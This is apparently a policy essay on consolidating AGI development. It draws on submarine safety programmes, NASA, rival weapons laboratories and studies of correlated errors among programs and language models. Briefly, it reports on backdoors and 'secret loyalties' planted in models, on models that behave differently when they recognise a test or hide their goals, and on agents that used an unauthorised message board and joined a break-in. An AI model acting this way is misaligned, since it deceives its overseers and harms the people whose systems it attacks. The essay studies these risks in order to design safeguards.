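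After Thresher sank, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It created SUBSAFE in June, less than two months later. WHRO credits Rickover with the reform, but Sullivan traces SUBSAFE's requirements to a court of inquiry and a review of Thresher's design.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE divides authority over a submarine between three groups:

- The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and answers for its cost and schedule.
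- The technical authority, a separate group of engineers, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow any exception.
- The safety office audits the work.

The retired admiral Eccles called this a "balanced separation of authorities" in *A Culture of Safety*, a 2014 presentation. A manager who is behind schedule can't relax a requirement, because someone else has authority over it. Before the submarine goes to sea, the manager presents the evidence to a senior official in front of the other two groups, and any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this is a hierarchy for approvals.

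The evidence has to be in writing. For a weld, it would include records of the metal, the inspection and the tests, with the signature of the worker who certified the job. The Navy calls this "objective quality evidence". Without it, Sullivan said, the Navy can't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

In a ship audit, auditors sample the records and trace a few critical parts, checking who installed each part, whether that person had the right training, who witnessed the test and where the metal came from. In a facility audit, they examine whether a shipyard, a design office or the Navy's own headquarters can do the work properly. If anyone later opens a certified system, they have to prove again that it meets the requirements.

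Staff also attend training every year. They watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Even so, standards slipped. The Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE in 1984 and set up the present independent safety office only in 1985. Audits found discrepancies, and a group of senior experts found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat requirements as goals. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency to the review. The Navy lost no certified submarine in those years, so counting losses would not have revealed these problems.

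### How good are the records?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. From then until at least June 2023, it lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

The Navy counts Scorpion separately because it had not certified the submarine under SUBSAFE. Sullivan added that, on the evidence, SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Leaving Scorpion out is reasonable when judging whether certification works. But any judgement of the Navy as an owner should include it, because the Navy was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after founding the programme.

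The earlier average overstates the improvement, since many of those losses involved primitive submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost only three submarines (Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher in 1963), or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2023, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though better technology may explain some of it.

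Naval Reactors has a longer record. By July 2003 it had built 27 types of reactor plant and accumulated over 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The total has since passed 7,700 reactor-years, according to DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* (2025). In April 2026 WTOP's *America 250* reported that no reactor accident had led to a death at sea.

Even this record can't show that the true accident rate is much lower than one in 2,600 reactor-years, or about one every 26 years for the Navy's roughly 100 reactors. At that rate, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one accident by now, so a higher rate is unlikely. The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. Thresher's reactor shut down and left the submarine without propulsion when it needed to climb, but the Navy treats the loss as a case of flooding.

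### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet state owned its nuclear submarines, the shipyards that built them and the design bureaus that designed them. It was at least as much a single owner as the US Navy, but its safety record was far worse.

In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant at sea. There was no backup cooling system, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight died of radiation sickness within weeks. In August 1985, workers refuelling another submarine, K-431, near Vladivostok accidentally started a chain reaction while lifting the reactor lid, causing an explosion that killed ten people. The submarines K-8, K-219 and Komsomolets sank between 1970 and 1989 after fires or explosions.

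The Soviet navy's safety problems arose without pressure from a domestic competitor. The navy rushed K-19 into service to catch up with the Americans. Shipyards worked to state-plan deadlines, and the navy sometimes accepted submarines with known defects so that a yard could meet its deadline. The authorities also kept accidents secret, which made it harder for other crews and designers to learn from them.

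The two countries differed in many other ways. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines, tried riskier designs and had weaker industrial quality control, so the comparison can't establish how much harm any one cause did. But it does show that a single owner with full control of a dangerous technology can neglect safety for decades.

### What NASA lacked

NASA was also a single owner, since it ran the whole American space shuttle programme. It began comparing its methods with the Navy's in August 2002, and NASA (2002) published the first results on 20 December. Six weeks later the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The second report followed in July 2003. Together they describe these differences:

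| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | Space shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled technical disputes | The director, after hearing any dissent | The technical authority, with appeals to senior officials | The programme manager, with appeals to senior officials |
| Exceptions to requirements | Usually refused | Rare for new submarines, and only if the technical authority and safety office agreed | Expected, with the programme manager's signature |
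| Tracing a critical part's full history | Before key events | Before certification | Only after something had gone wrong |
| Regular training on past disasters | Yes | Yes, every year | No formal requirement |

The shuttle's programme manager could weigh safety requirements against cost and schedule. Safety and engineering directors gave advice but had no veto. NASA's safety offices also had conflicting jobs, because they checked work they had helped programmes to do. The Navy had used the Challenger disaster to train its staff for years, but NASA had no comparable course.

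The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, reached a similar conclusion. It found that people throughout NASA had tolerated foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank without enough engineering justification, and that safety staff had kept silent. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed both the foam and the disappearance of NASA's internal checks and balances. In a 2004 plan for applying the board's report across the agency, NASA described a new engineering and safety centre that carried out independent tests and reviews.

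An inspector general, an advisory council, a safety panel and Congress's auditors all examined NASA's shuttle, while outside safety reviews of Naval Reactors came mainly from the civilian nuclear regulator and covered only new designs. So the number of outsiders watching an organisation matters less than whether anyone can make it stop and fix a problem.

The comparison is a little unfair to NASA, and the Navy's methods might not have prevented the Columbia disaster. Naval reactors have large safety margins and usually give their operators time to respond, whereas a shuttle failure could turn catastrophic very quickly. NASA also had less experience to learn from, because the shuttle had flown for far fewer hours than the Navy had run reactors.

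### One owner or divided powers?

The best test of single ownership is the US Navy. It owned all the country's naval submarines both before and after 1963, but it changed its internal rules, and the loss rate then fell sharply. This suggests that the rules caused most of the improvement.

It is harder to say which rules mattered, because the two programmes arranged authority in nearly opposite ways. SUBSAFE separated the people responsible for the schedule from those responsible for the requirements, whereas in Naval Reactors the same director settled disputes over both. NASA concluded that in this respect Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE.

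Naval Reactors had other protections. The director understood the technology and would probably still be in the job when a bad decision caused trouble. The three main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gained little by cutting corners to finish early. The two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, reviewed each other's designs and had to send headquarters their recommendations without first finding out what it wanted to hear.

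Authority over each submarine as a whole was still divided. The managers who built submarines couldn't overrule Naval Reactors about the reactor, or SUBSAFE's technical authority about the hull. Other offices handled weapons safety and fire safety. So both programmes fit the view that whoever is responsible for finishing on time should not make the final decisions on safety. The shuttle programme broke this rule, and the Soviet navy seems to have too.

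Single ownership did help. After Thresher sank, the Navy could limit the whole fleet's diving depth without negotiating with anyone. It could also impose the same requirements on every shipyard and use what crews learned at sea to improve the specification for the next class of submarine. A regulator with authority over several owners could also set operating limits and common requirements. Using one crew's experience to improve later designs is harder when owners keep secrets from each other, but separately owned civilian nuclear plants manage some of this through shared reporting bodies.

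But two private companies build the Navy's submarines, and the Navy inspects their work as the customer. Thomas Beckett, the deputy director of Naval Reactors, described his organisation as a "demanding and well-educated customer". If AI laboratories simply merged, no separate customer would inspect their work. A government project that hired contractors would be closer to the Navy's arrangement, provided the government employed enough experts to judge the contractors' work.

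Naval Reactors also learned from other owners' accidents. By May 2003 it had given its seminar on the Challenger accident 143 times, and over 5,000 of its staff had attended since 1996. It also taught the lessons of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1, an Army reactor. A worldwide AGI monopoly would have no other developers' accidents to study.

### What an AGI project could copy

Beckett warned the safety board that the lessons of Naval Reactors might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. However, either a merged project or a company could easily copy some of the methods.

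A developer could give the person responsible for releasing a model on time no power over its safety thresholds. It could treat retraining as the Navy treats opening up a certified system, so that the old safety case no longer counts until someone has repeated the relevant tests. It could send every report of minor misbehaviour to its leaders and other teams. Under such a rule, OpenAI's security staff would probably have known about the agents' unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

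An AGI project would be harder to staff than Naval Reactors, which recruits people straight from college, trains them for months and keeps the best for their whole careers. The AGI project would have to start with researchers who had learned their habits at competing companies. Organizations can also lose expertise. In the late 1990s the command that runs SUBSAFE was losing about 750 engineers a year, and it needed permission to overstaff so that experienced engineers could train their replacements.

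The biggest difference is that submarine engineers know what they are checking for. They can calculate the pressure at a given depth, specify a joint that will withstand it, and test the joint with ultrasound. AI developers have no comparable specification for a model that won't deceive them. They could keep perfect records of every test and still be testing the wrong thing. Unlike a pipe joint, a model that recognises a test might also behave differently during it.

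An AGI project's safety requirements would be more like the shuttle programme's than SUBSAFE's. The Navy can refuse nearly all exceptions because it sets only requirements it knows engineers can meet. NASA set some requirements it expected to miss, so its managers got used to signing waivers. If an AGI project required proof of alignment before anyone knew how to provide it, the project would have to either halt work or weaken the requirement, and a manager in a hurry would prefer to weaken it.

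Submarine designs are stable too. Naval Reactors introduced 27 plant designs in 55 years, and it avoids changing an existing design without a clear benefit. An AI developer may release several models in one year, each with abilities the last one lacked, so experience with earlier models is less useful for predicting the next one's faults.

The Navy wrote SUBSAFE's rules after losing the submarine Thresher and the 129 people aboard, and revised them 37 times in the next 11 years. It could do this because the rest of the fleet was intact. If the first serious AGI failure were irreversible, nobody could write rules afterwards. A project would have to learn from smaller incidents, and respond to something like the Hugging Face break-in as thoroughly as the Navy responded to the loss of Thresher.

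## Can one project keep rival teams inside it?

Supporters of consolidation can answer the monoculture objection by proposing rival teams within the single project, each with its own approach and a reason to find fault with the others. Governments have tried this several times, with mixed results.

### When several teams are better than one

The economist Richard Nelson studied this question for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favoured running several projects side by side when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. He argued that managers should test several designs before dropping any.

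Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out the example that Nelson published in 1961, about developing a fighter aircraft:

1. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months.
2. Tests then show whether the design is good (a 40 percent chance) or poor (60 percent).
3. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes 20 months. Finishing a poor one costs $100 million and takes 50 months.
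4. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and chooses a good design if it has one.

With n prototypes, the chance that every design is poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ. The last column adds $1 million for each month the Air Force has to wait.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
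|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

A second prototype saves the Air Force more than it costs, because it lowers the chance of ending up with a poor design. If delay is expensive, a third is worth building too.

Scherer points out that Nelson omitted the option of trying designs one at a time. If the Air Force starts a new prototype only when the last one is poor, and stops after three, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is a problem for supporters of consolidation, because a project with no rivals can wait, so its managers would have less reason to pay for parallel teams. The best remaining reason would be that teams working at the same time can criticize each other's work.

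The example also assumes that tests always distinguish a good design from a poor one. If they are right only three times in four, a second prototype raises the chance of finishing a good design from 40 percent to 52 percent, rather than to the 64 percent expected with perfect tests. The cost including delay is then $148.4 million, slightly more than with one prototype. Extra teams can also make a bad outcome more likely. If the project goes ahead only with a design that passes, the chance that it goes ahead with a poor one rises from 15 percent with one team to 28 percent with three, because there are more flawed designs that might pass. Alignment tests may well be this unreliable, so having more teams could make things worse for an AGI project that simply picked the one with the best test results.

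One advantage of a single project over separate companies is that its manager could choose the number of teams. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that some duplicated research is worthwhile under uncertainty, but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

### Parallel routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best example of this strategy within a single organisation. According to Scherer, the US government at first backed five ways of producing the explosive material, and in May 1942 officials expected each to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 they had proved intractable and officials cancelled the plant. The other four methods went into production. If the government had chosen only one method in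 1941, it could easily have chosen centrifuges.

Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. A gun design fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, while an implosion design uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of it. In 1943 the laboratory planned to use the gun for both metals, and only a small group under Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors gives off so many stray neutrons that a gun would bring the pieces together too slowly and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July, and in August Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki a year later used that design.

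Neddermeyer's small group kept work on the second design going, so Oppenheimer could move much of the laboratory onto it within weeks. Separate companies would find that harder, since a company whose method failed would have to buy or copy a competitor's. But Segrè's measurements were hard to dispute. If the evidence against the gun design had been as ambiguous as most evidence about alignment, the people who had spent a year on it might have defended it for much longer.

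### Spare capacity at Hanford

The reactors that made the plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State, nearly failed too. The first one started up on 26 September 1944 and shut down the next day. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, Enrico Fermi and colleagues worked through the night and calculated that the cause was xenon-135, a product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons and so "poisoned" the reactor.

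The physicist Eugene Wigner had designed the reactor with 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont, the chemical company that built it, had put in 2,004. Some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Engineers loaded the spare tubes with fuel until the reaction overcame the xenon. Bankoff (2004) recalled in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the reactor settled at a steady power with about 1,950 tubes in use, so it needed nearly all the spare tubes.

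People disagree about who deserves credit for the larger reactor. Bankoff, who worked on the project, credits Hood Worthington, DuPont's head of design, who followed the usual chemical engineering practice of adding a third to the calculated capacity. Weinberg (2004), replying under the same title, had heard that Fermi first suggested the larger reactor and that George Graves of DuPont made the decision. Weinberg also explained that Wigner's design was small because uranium was scarce at the time. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that something like the poisoning could happen, but nobody had observed the effect in earlier reactors, which ran at much lower power.

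DuPont's engineers came from a different profession rather than a rival team, and their professional habits protected the reactor from a fault they couldn't have identified in advance. A project of only physicists in a hurry might have built only 1,500 tubes. But spare capacity helps only when more of the same thing solves the problem. More computing power won't make a deceptive model honest, though a reserve of it would let a project run unplanned safety tests.

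### Livermore and Los Alamos

In 1952 the US government founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes Livermore's task as pursuing deliberately different designs, partly to reduce the risk of "groupthink or blind spots". The government thus answered the monoculture objection while keeping ownership of the programme.

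Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it began to succeed in 1955. Livermore and Los Alamos held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. When a test went wrong, they shared the results to find the flaw. They rarely reviewed each other's work formally in those years, because a nuclear test showed whether a design worked.

That changed after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Teams from each laboratory now review the other's design problems every year, as Bartman (2023), a writer at Los Alamos, explained. When Bartman wrote, both laboratories ran simulations on a supercomputer at Livermore, but they used separate codes so that they could compare the results. This is the closest parallel to alignment, because the reviewers can't run the one test that would settle the question. The National Academies concluded that independent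 teams using different methods had increased confidence in the weapons, though this is an expert judgement that no test explosion has checked.

The X-ray laser shows both the value of a rival and the difficulty of dissent within one laboratory. Livermore wanted to use a nuclear explosion to power a beam that could destroy missiles. In 1985 Los Alamos scientists warned that a flawed instrument might have invalidated Livermore's tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’*. The National Academies credits Los Alamos with showing that the concept was infeasible. *SDI Program* (1986), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no design flaw as such, but confirmed that some measurements had been inaccurate and noted that Livermore's own scientists had raised questions about them. The critics the GAO interviewed generally supported the research.

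Meanwhile Edward Teller, one of Livermore's founders, was making large claims for the laser. In December 1984 he told the government's chief arms negotiator that a device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the work, drafted a correction calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". Livermore's director preferred that he not send it, and Woodruff didn't. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports, however, that Woodruff briefed the negotiator in person for two hours, and that his own official statements had resembled many of Teller's. Still, a Los Alamos scientist wouldn't have needed the Livermore director's approval to send a correction.

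Rivals can also compete without correcting each other. In a later contest to design a "Reliable Replacement Warhead", managers gave the two laboratories' experts no chance to criticise each other's ideas before presenting the final designs to officials. The National Academies found that this reduced the value of the exercise and caused deep resentment. Rivals may also stop criticising each other when they compete less. The Cato Institute (2013) observed that the US Navy and Air Force stopped criticising each other's nuclear weapons after competition between them faded in the 1960s.

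### The F-35's second engine

The F-35 fighter was supposed to have a choice of two engines. Congress required the competition in the 1996 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012). Pratt & Whitney built the main engine, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed the alternative.

The Pentagon came to see the second engine as a duplicate it couldn't afford, and stopped requesting money for it in its 2007 budget. GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2006) found that the decision to cancel was not based on a comprehensive analysis. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* calculated that competition would repay its cost if it saved about 10 to 13 percent over the life of the programme, and noted that engine competition on the F-16 had been projected to save at least that much. But a Pentagon review predicted no net savings, and the Institute for Defense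 Analyses estimated that savings of about 18 percent were needed to break even, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Congress funded the second engine through 2010 against the Pentagon's wishes, then stopped. General Electric and Rolls-Royce abandoned it in December 2011. The Pentagon may have been right about the money. But the dispute was mostly about savings, which are easier to estimate than the value of having a second engine if the first develops a fault that affects every aircraft. A rival alignment team would be hard to justify at budget time for the same reason, because in most years it couldn't point to a disaster it had prevented.

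### When extra checkers make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, for three reasons. An extra guard can defeat the whole system, for example by helping thieves. Guards may also work less hard when they expect colleagues to do the job, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

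Suppose each guard independently stops 90 percent of attacks but has a 1 percent chance of being an accomplice who lets the thieves in. An attack succeeds 10.9 percent of the time with one guard, 3.0 percent with two, and 3.1 percent with three, because the third guard adds slightly more danger than protection. In an AGI project, every team that could copy the model weights would add a similar risk.

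The third reason may be the most relevant to AI. If a second team halves the chance that any given release is dangerous, and managers respond by releasing twice as many models, the expected number of dangerous releases stays the same.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mainly theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simplified security system in *How a System Backfires* supported two of the three mechanisms. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance and thought the problem arose in almost any safety-critical work.

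But guards all do the same job, whereas rival research teams try different approaches and want to be proved right. A team that gains from finding a competitor's mistake is less tempted to leave the checking to others. Sagan's warning therefore applies more to a project that adds a fourth reviewer to every safety case than to one that funds a second approach to alignment. It would apply to the second project too if each team assumed the other was running the dull safety tests.

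### What rival teams in an AGI project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each alignment agenda its own team, because nobody knows which agenda, if any, will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising. This fits Nelson's conditions well while the experiments are small. Suppose a training run would take nine months using all of a project's computing power. If five teams each used 2 percent of that power, the run would take ten months on the remaining 90 percent, assuming that speed rises in proportion to computing power. If a rival team instead needed a third of the power to train a frontier model, the run would take thirteen and a half months.

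Merging rival teams is riskier without a decisive test between their approaches. Oppenheimer could safely put most of his people on implosion because a measurement had ruled out the plutonium gun. An alignment agenda might look promising mainly because the project's leaders like it, so the project would do better to keep at least one team that disagrees, even after most researchers have moved to the favoured agenda. If all the alignment teams studied the same model, they would share any blind spot in its training records, even though they had different ideas about how to fix the model.

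To survive, rival teams would probably need:

- **A protected budget.** The F-35's second engine outlasted the Pentagon's opposition only while Congress paid for it. Someone other than the project's leaders would have to set the rival team's funding, preferably for several years at a time.
- **Separate leadership.** A team's head shouldn't need permission from the people whose work the team criticises, as Woodruff in effect did.
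- **Their own computing power.** This needn't mean a separate data centre. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, each had a third of the time on the supercomputer they shared. But a team that has to ask its rival for time will struggle to run the experiments its rival would rather not see.
- **A right to report outside the project.** The team should be able to take its evidence to the board, Congress or an independent regulator.

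The last of these would probably need new law. US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger may be hard to prove in AI. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. For disputes inside the project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews the complaint and the critic can appeal. Ideally, the panel's members come from outside the critic's chain of command.

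Rival teams also need to build models themselves. According to the National Academies, Sandia once had to move projects to its California branch because the branch didn't have enough design work to maintain its expertise. A team that only criticised other people's models would gradually lose the skill to criticise them well.

### Is it still one project?

A project with all these protections would have one owner but several research programmes. It would keep some of the main advantages claimed for consolidation, since the teams wouldn't compete for customers and one authority could stop them all, as the US government did when it ended nuclear testing at both laboratories in 1992. But the project would lose part of the benefit of pooling, because the teams would repeat some work and keep some methods separate.

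An owner with the power to stop every rival team can also close one of them. Livermore has faced this threat. Washington Monthly reported that some members of a task force on the weapons complex privately supported combining the two laboratories, which would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore. A separate company can lose an argument with a competitor and survive, but a rival team inside a monopoly has that security only if a legislature or some other outside body guarantees it. That guarantee can be withdrawn, as it was when Congress changed its mind about the F-35 engine.

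Rival teams would be easiest to protect at the start. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would begin with three groups of researchers that already had their own leaders, models and training software. If managers combined the groups and later regretted it, they would have to build a rival from nothing, and Livermore took about three years to produce a working design. But managers would want to combine the groups from the first day, because one reason to merge is to eliminate duplicated work.

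## How strong is the objection that one project shares one set of blind spots?

A project keeps rival teams so that somebody will notice what everyone else has missed. Critics of consolidation think separate companies already provide this without anyone having to arrange it. They expect a merger to remove three things:

- Independent methods. Five companies that train and test their models differently are unlikely to make every mistake together.
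- Outsiders who can recognise a mistake. Few people have trained a frontier model, so the best-qualified critics of one company probably work for its competitors.
- People who gain by exposing it. A competitor can win customers by showing that a product is unsafe. After a merger, its staff would be criticising their own employer.

The objection is especially serious when somebody plants a fault on purpose. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalties" for hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or a small group. The system might give advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Forethought expects a single project could probably install such loyalties more easily, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose them. The project's leaders might be both the culprits and the people running the investigation.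 If investigators searched the training data with the project's only frontier model, they would be using the suspect model to help inspect itself. But Forethought concedes that fierce competition could also help a culprit, because a chief executive could use the race as an excuse to skip checks and balances.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that in a secret project, only company leaders and a few officials would read the reports on risk and decide which concerns to take seriously. It cites the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and correctly concluded that the test was safe, but outsiders had no chance to check their work.

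A monopoly might also become less responsive to outsiders. Organisations behave well partly because they need customers, recruits and partners, who can refuse to deal with them. A project powerful enough to do without these people could ignore their complaints, and it would attract people who want that kind of power. Keeping two or three projects would reduce this danger, provided they didn't collude.

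### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The claim about methods assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. Some software engineers made the same assumption when they proposed N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs.

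Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

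Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

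About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

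Knight and Leveson tested one short program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. They warned that the result might not hold for other software, and they didn't conclude that extra versions were useless. But they showed that separating people isn't enough to make their mistakes independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Both programs failed in exactly the same cases in 65 percent of pairs of faulty programs from the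 same coding system and 55 percent of pairs from different systems.

Voting among different programs still cut failures by about two thirds. A single program failed in 387 cases on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed in 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group of three would have failed in only about 0.3 cases, less than a thousandth as many as a single program.

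### How often AI models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

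After Kim and colleagues allowed for other characteristics, having the same developer raised the match rate by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the first set, where a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised the match rate by about five points. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

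Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can attract every model and an answer key can be wrong. But researchers have since found shared errors in other kinds of task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes contain as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes contained as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

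Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the same kind of correlation for 15 models from nine companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 models with public weights, using the models' internal activity to predict whether they would accept a claim as true. All three studies found that models from one company or family share only slightly more errors than models from different ones:

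| Study and task | Correlation within a company or family | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, judging sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Even the largest of these differences had little practical effect. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. When they used another method to read the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. How often two checkers miss the same error depends on how accurate each one is as well as how alike they are, so adding a more accurate checker can help more than adding one that is merely different.

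Forecasting is closer to what a safety reviewer does, because it involves judgement about uncertain events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were worth between four and six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. People from outside a project may therefore be more useful checkers than another company's AI.

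Average correlations can hide the most dangerous case, in which everybody misses the same thing. When Chen gave 67 models from 21 companies 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or about 5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent. Chen could count these failures only because the problems had known answers, but nobody has known answers to check against when testing whether a frontier model is hiding its goals.

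It isn't clear whether models will make more similar errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, but in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models made more distinctive programming errors than the weaker ones.

All these studies measured models, but a company's safety also depends on its staff and procedures. Competing companies have been similar in those respects too. Several of them relied on the same firm, Irregular, for security tests, and researchers take their habits with them when they move between companies.

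### What a merger would lose

Suppose five companies each provide one AI checker, and the checkers' errors have the correlation of 0.46 that Chen found between companies on mixed questions. By Kohli's formula, the five checkers are worth 1.8 independent votes. Five different checkers from a single company, at a correlation of 0.53, would be worth 1.6. So a merged project that kept five different models would lose only about a tenth of the companies' current independent judgement, which weakens the claim that a merger would destroy many independent methods.

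The loss would be greater if the project replaced the five models with one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when one small model estimated the same quantity twice, the errors had a correlation of 0.91. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. At a correlation of 0.91, five checks are worth only about 1.1 votes. For methods, then, the main danger is using one model for everything, which a merger would encourage because maintaining several frontier models is expensive. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of many similar agents failing together. Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that hundreds of agents took part and few refused.

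The evidence is an equal problem for supporters of consolidation who rely on internal review. If models from competing companies share so many errors, review teams with the same managers, training and tools are unlikely to be independent. If their judgements were as similar as those of the models in Chen's study, approval of a safety case by five teams would provide less support than approval by two independent teams.

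Teams that used the same AI for checking would probably be even more alike. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent errors would have given, while groups from a single model achieved only 24 percent. The single-model groups were still right more often, 94 percent of the time compared with 91 percent, probably because more of those groups came from the best models. A project with one excellent model might therefore make fewer mistakes than several companies would, but catch a smaller share of them.

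Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model counted shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A merged project would have no frontier model from another company to mark its own models' answers.

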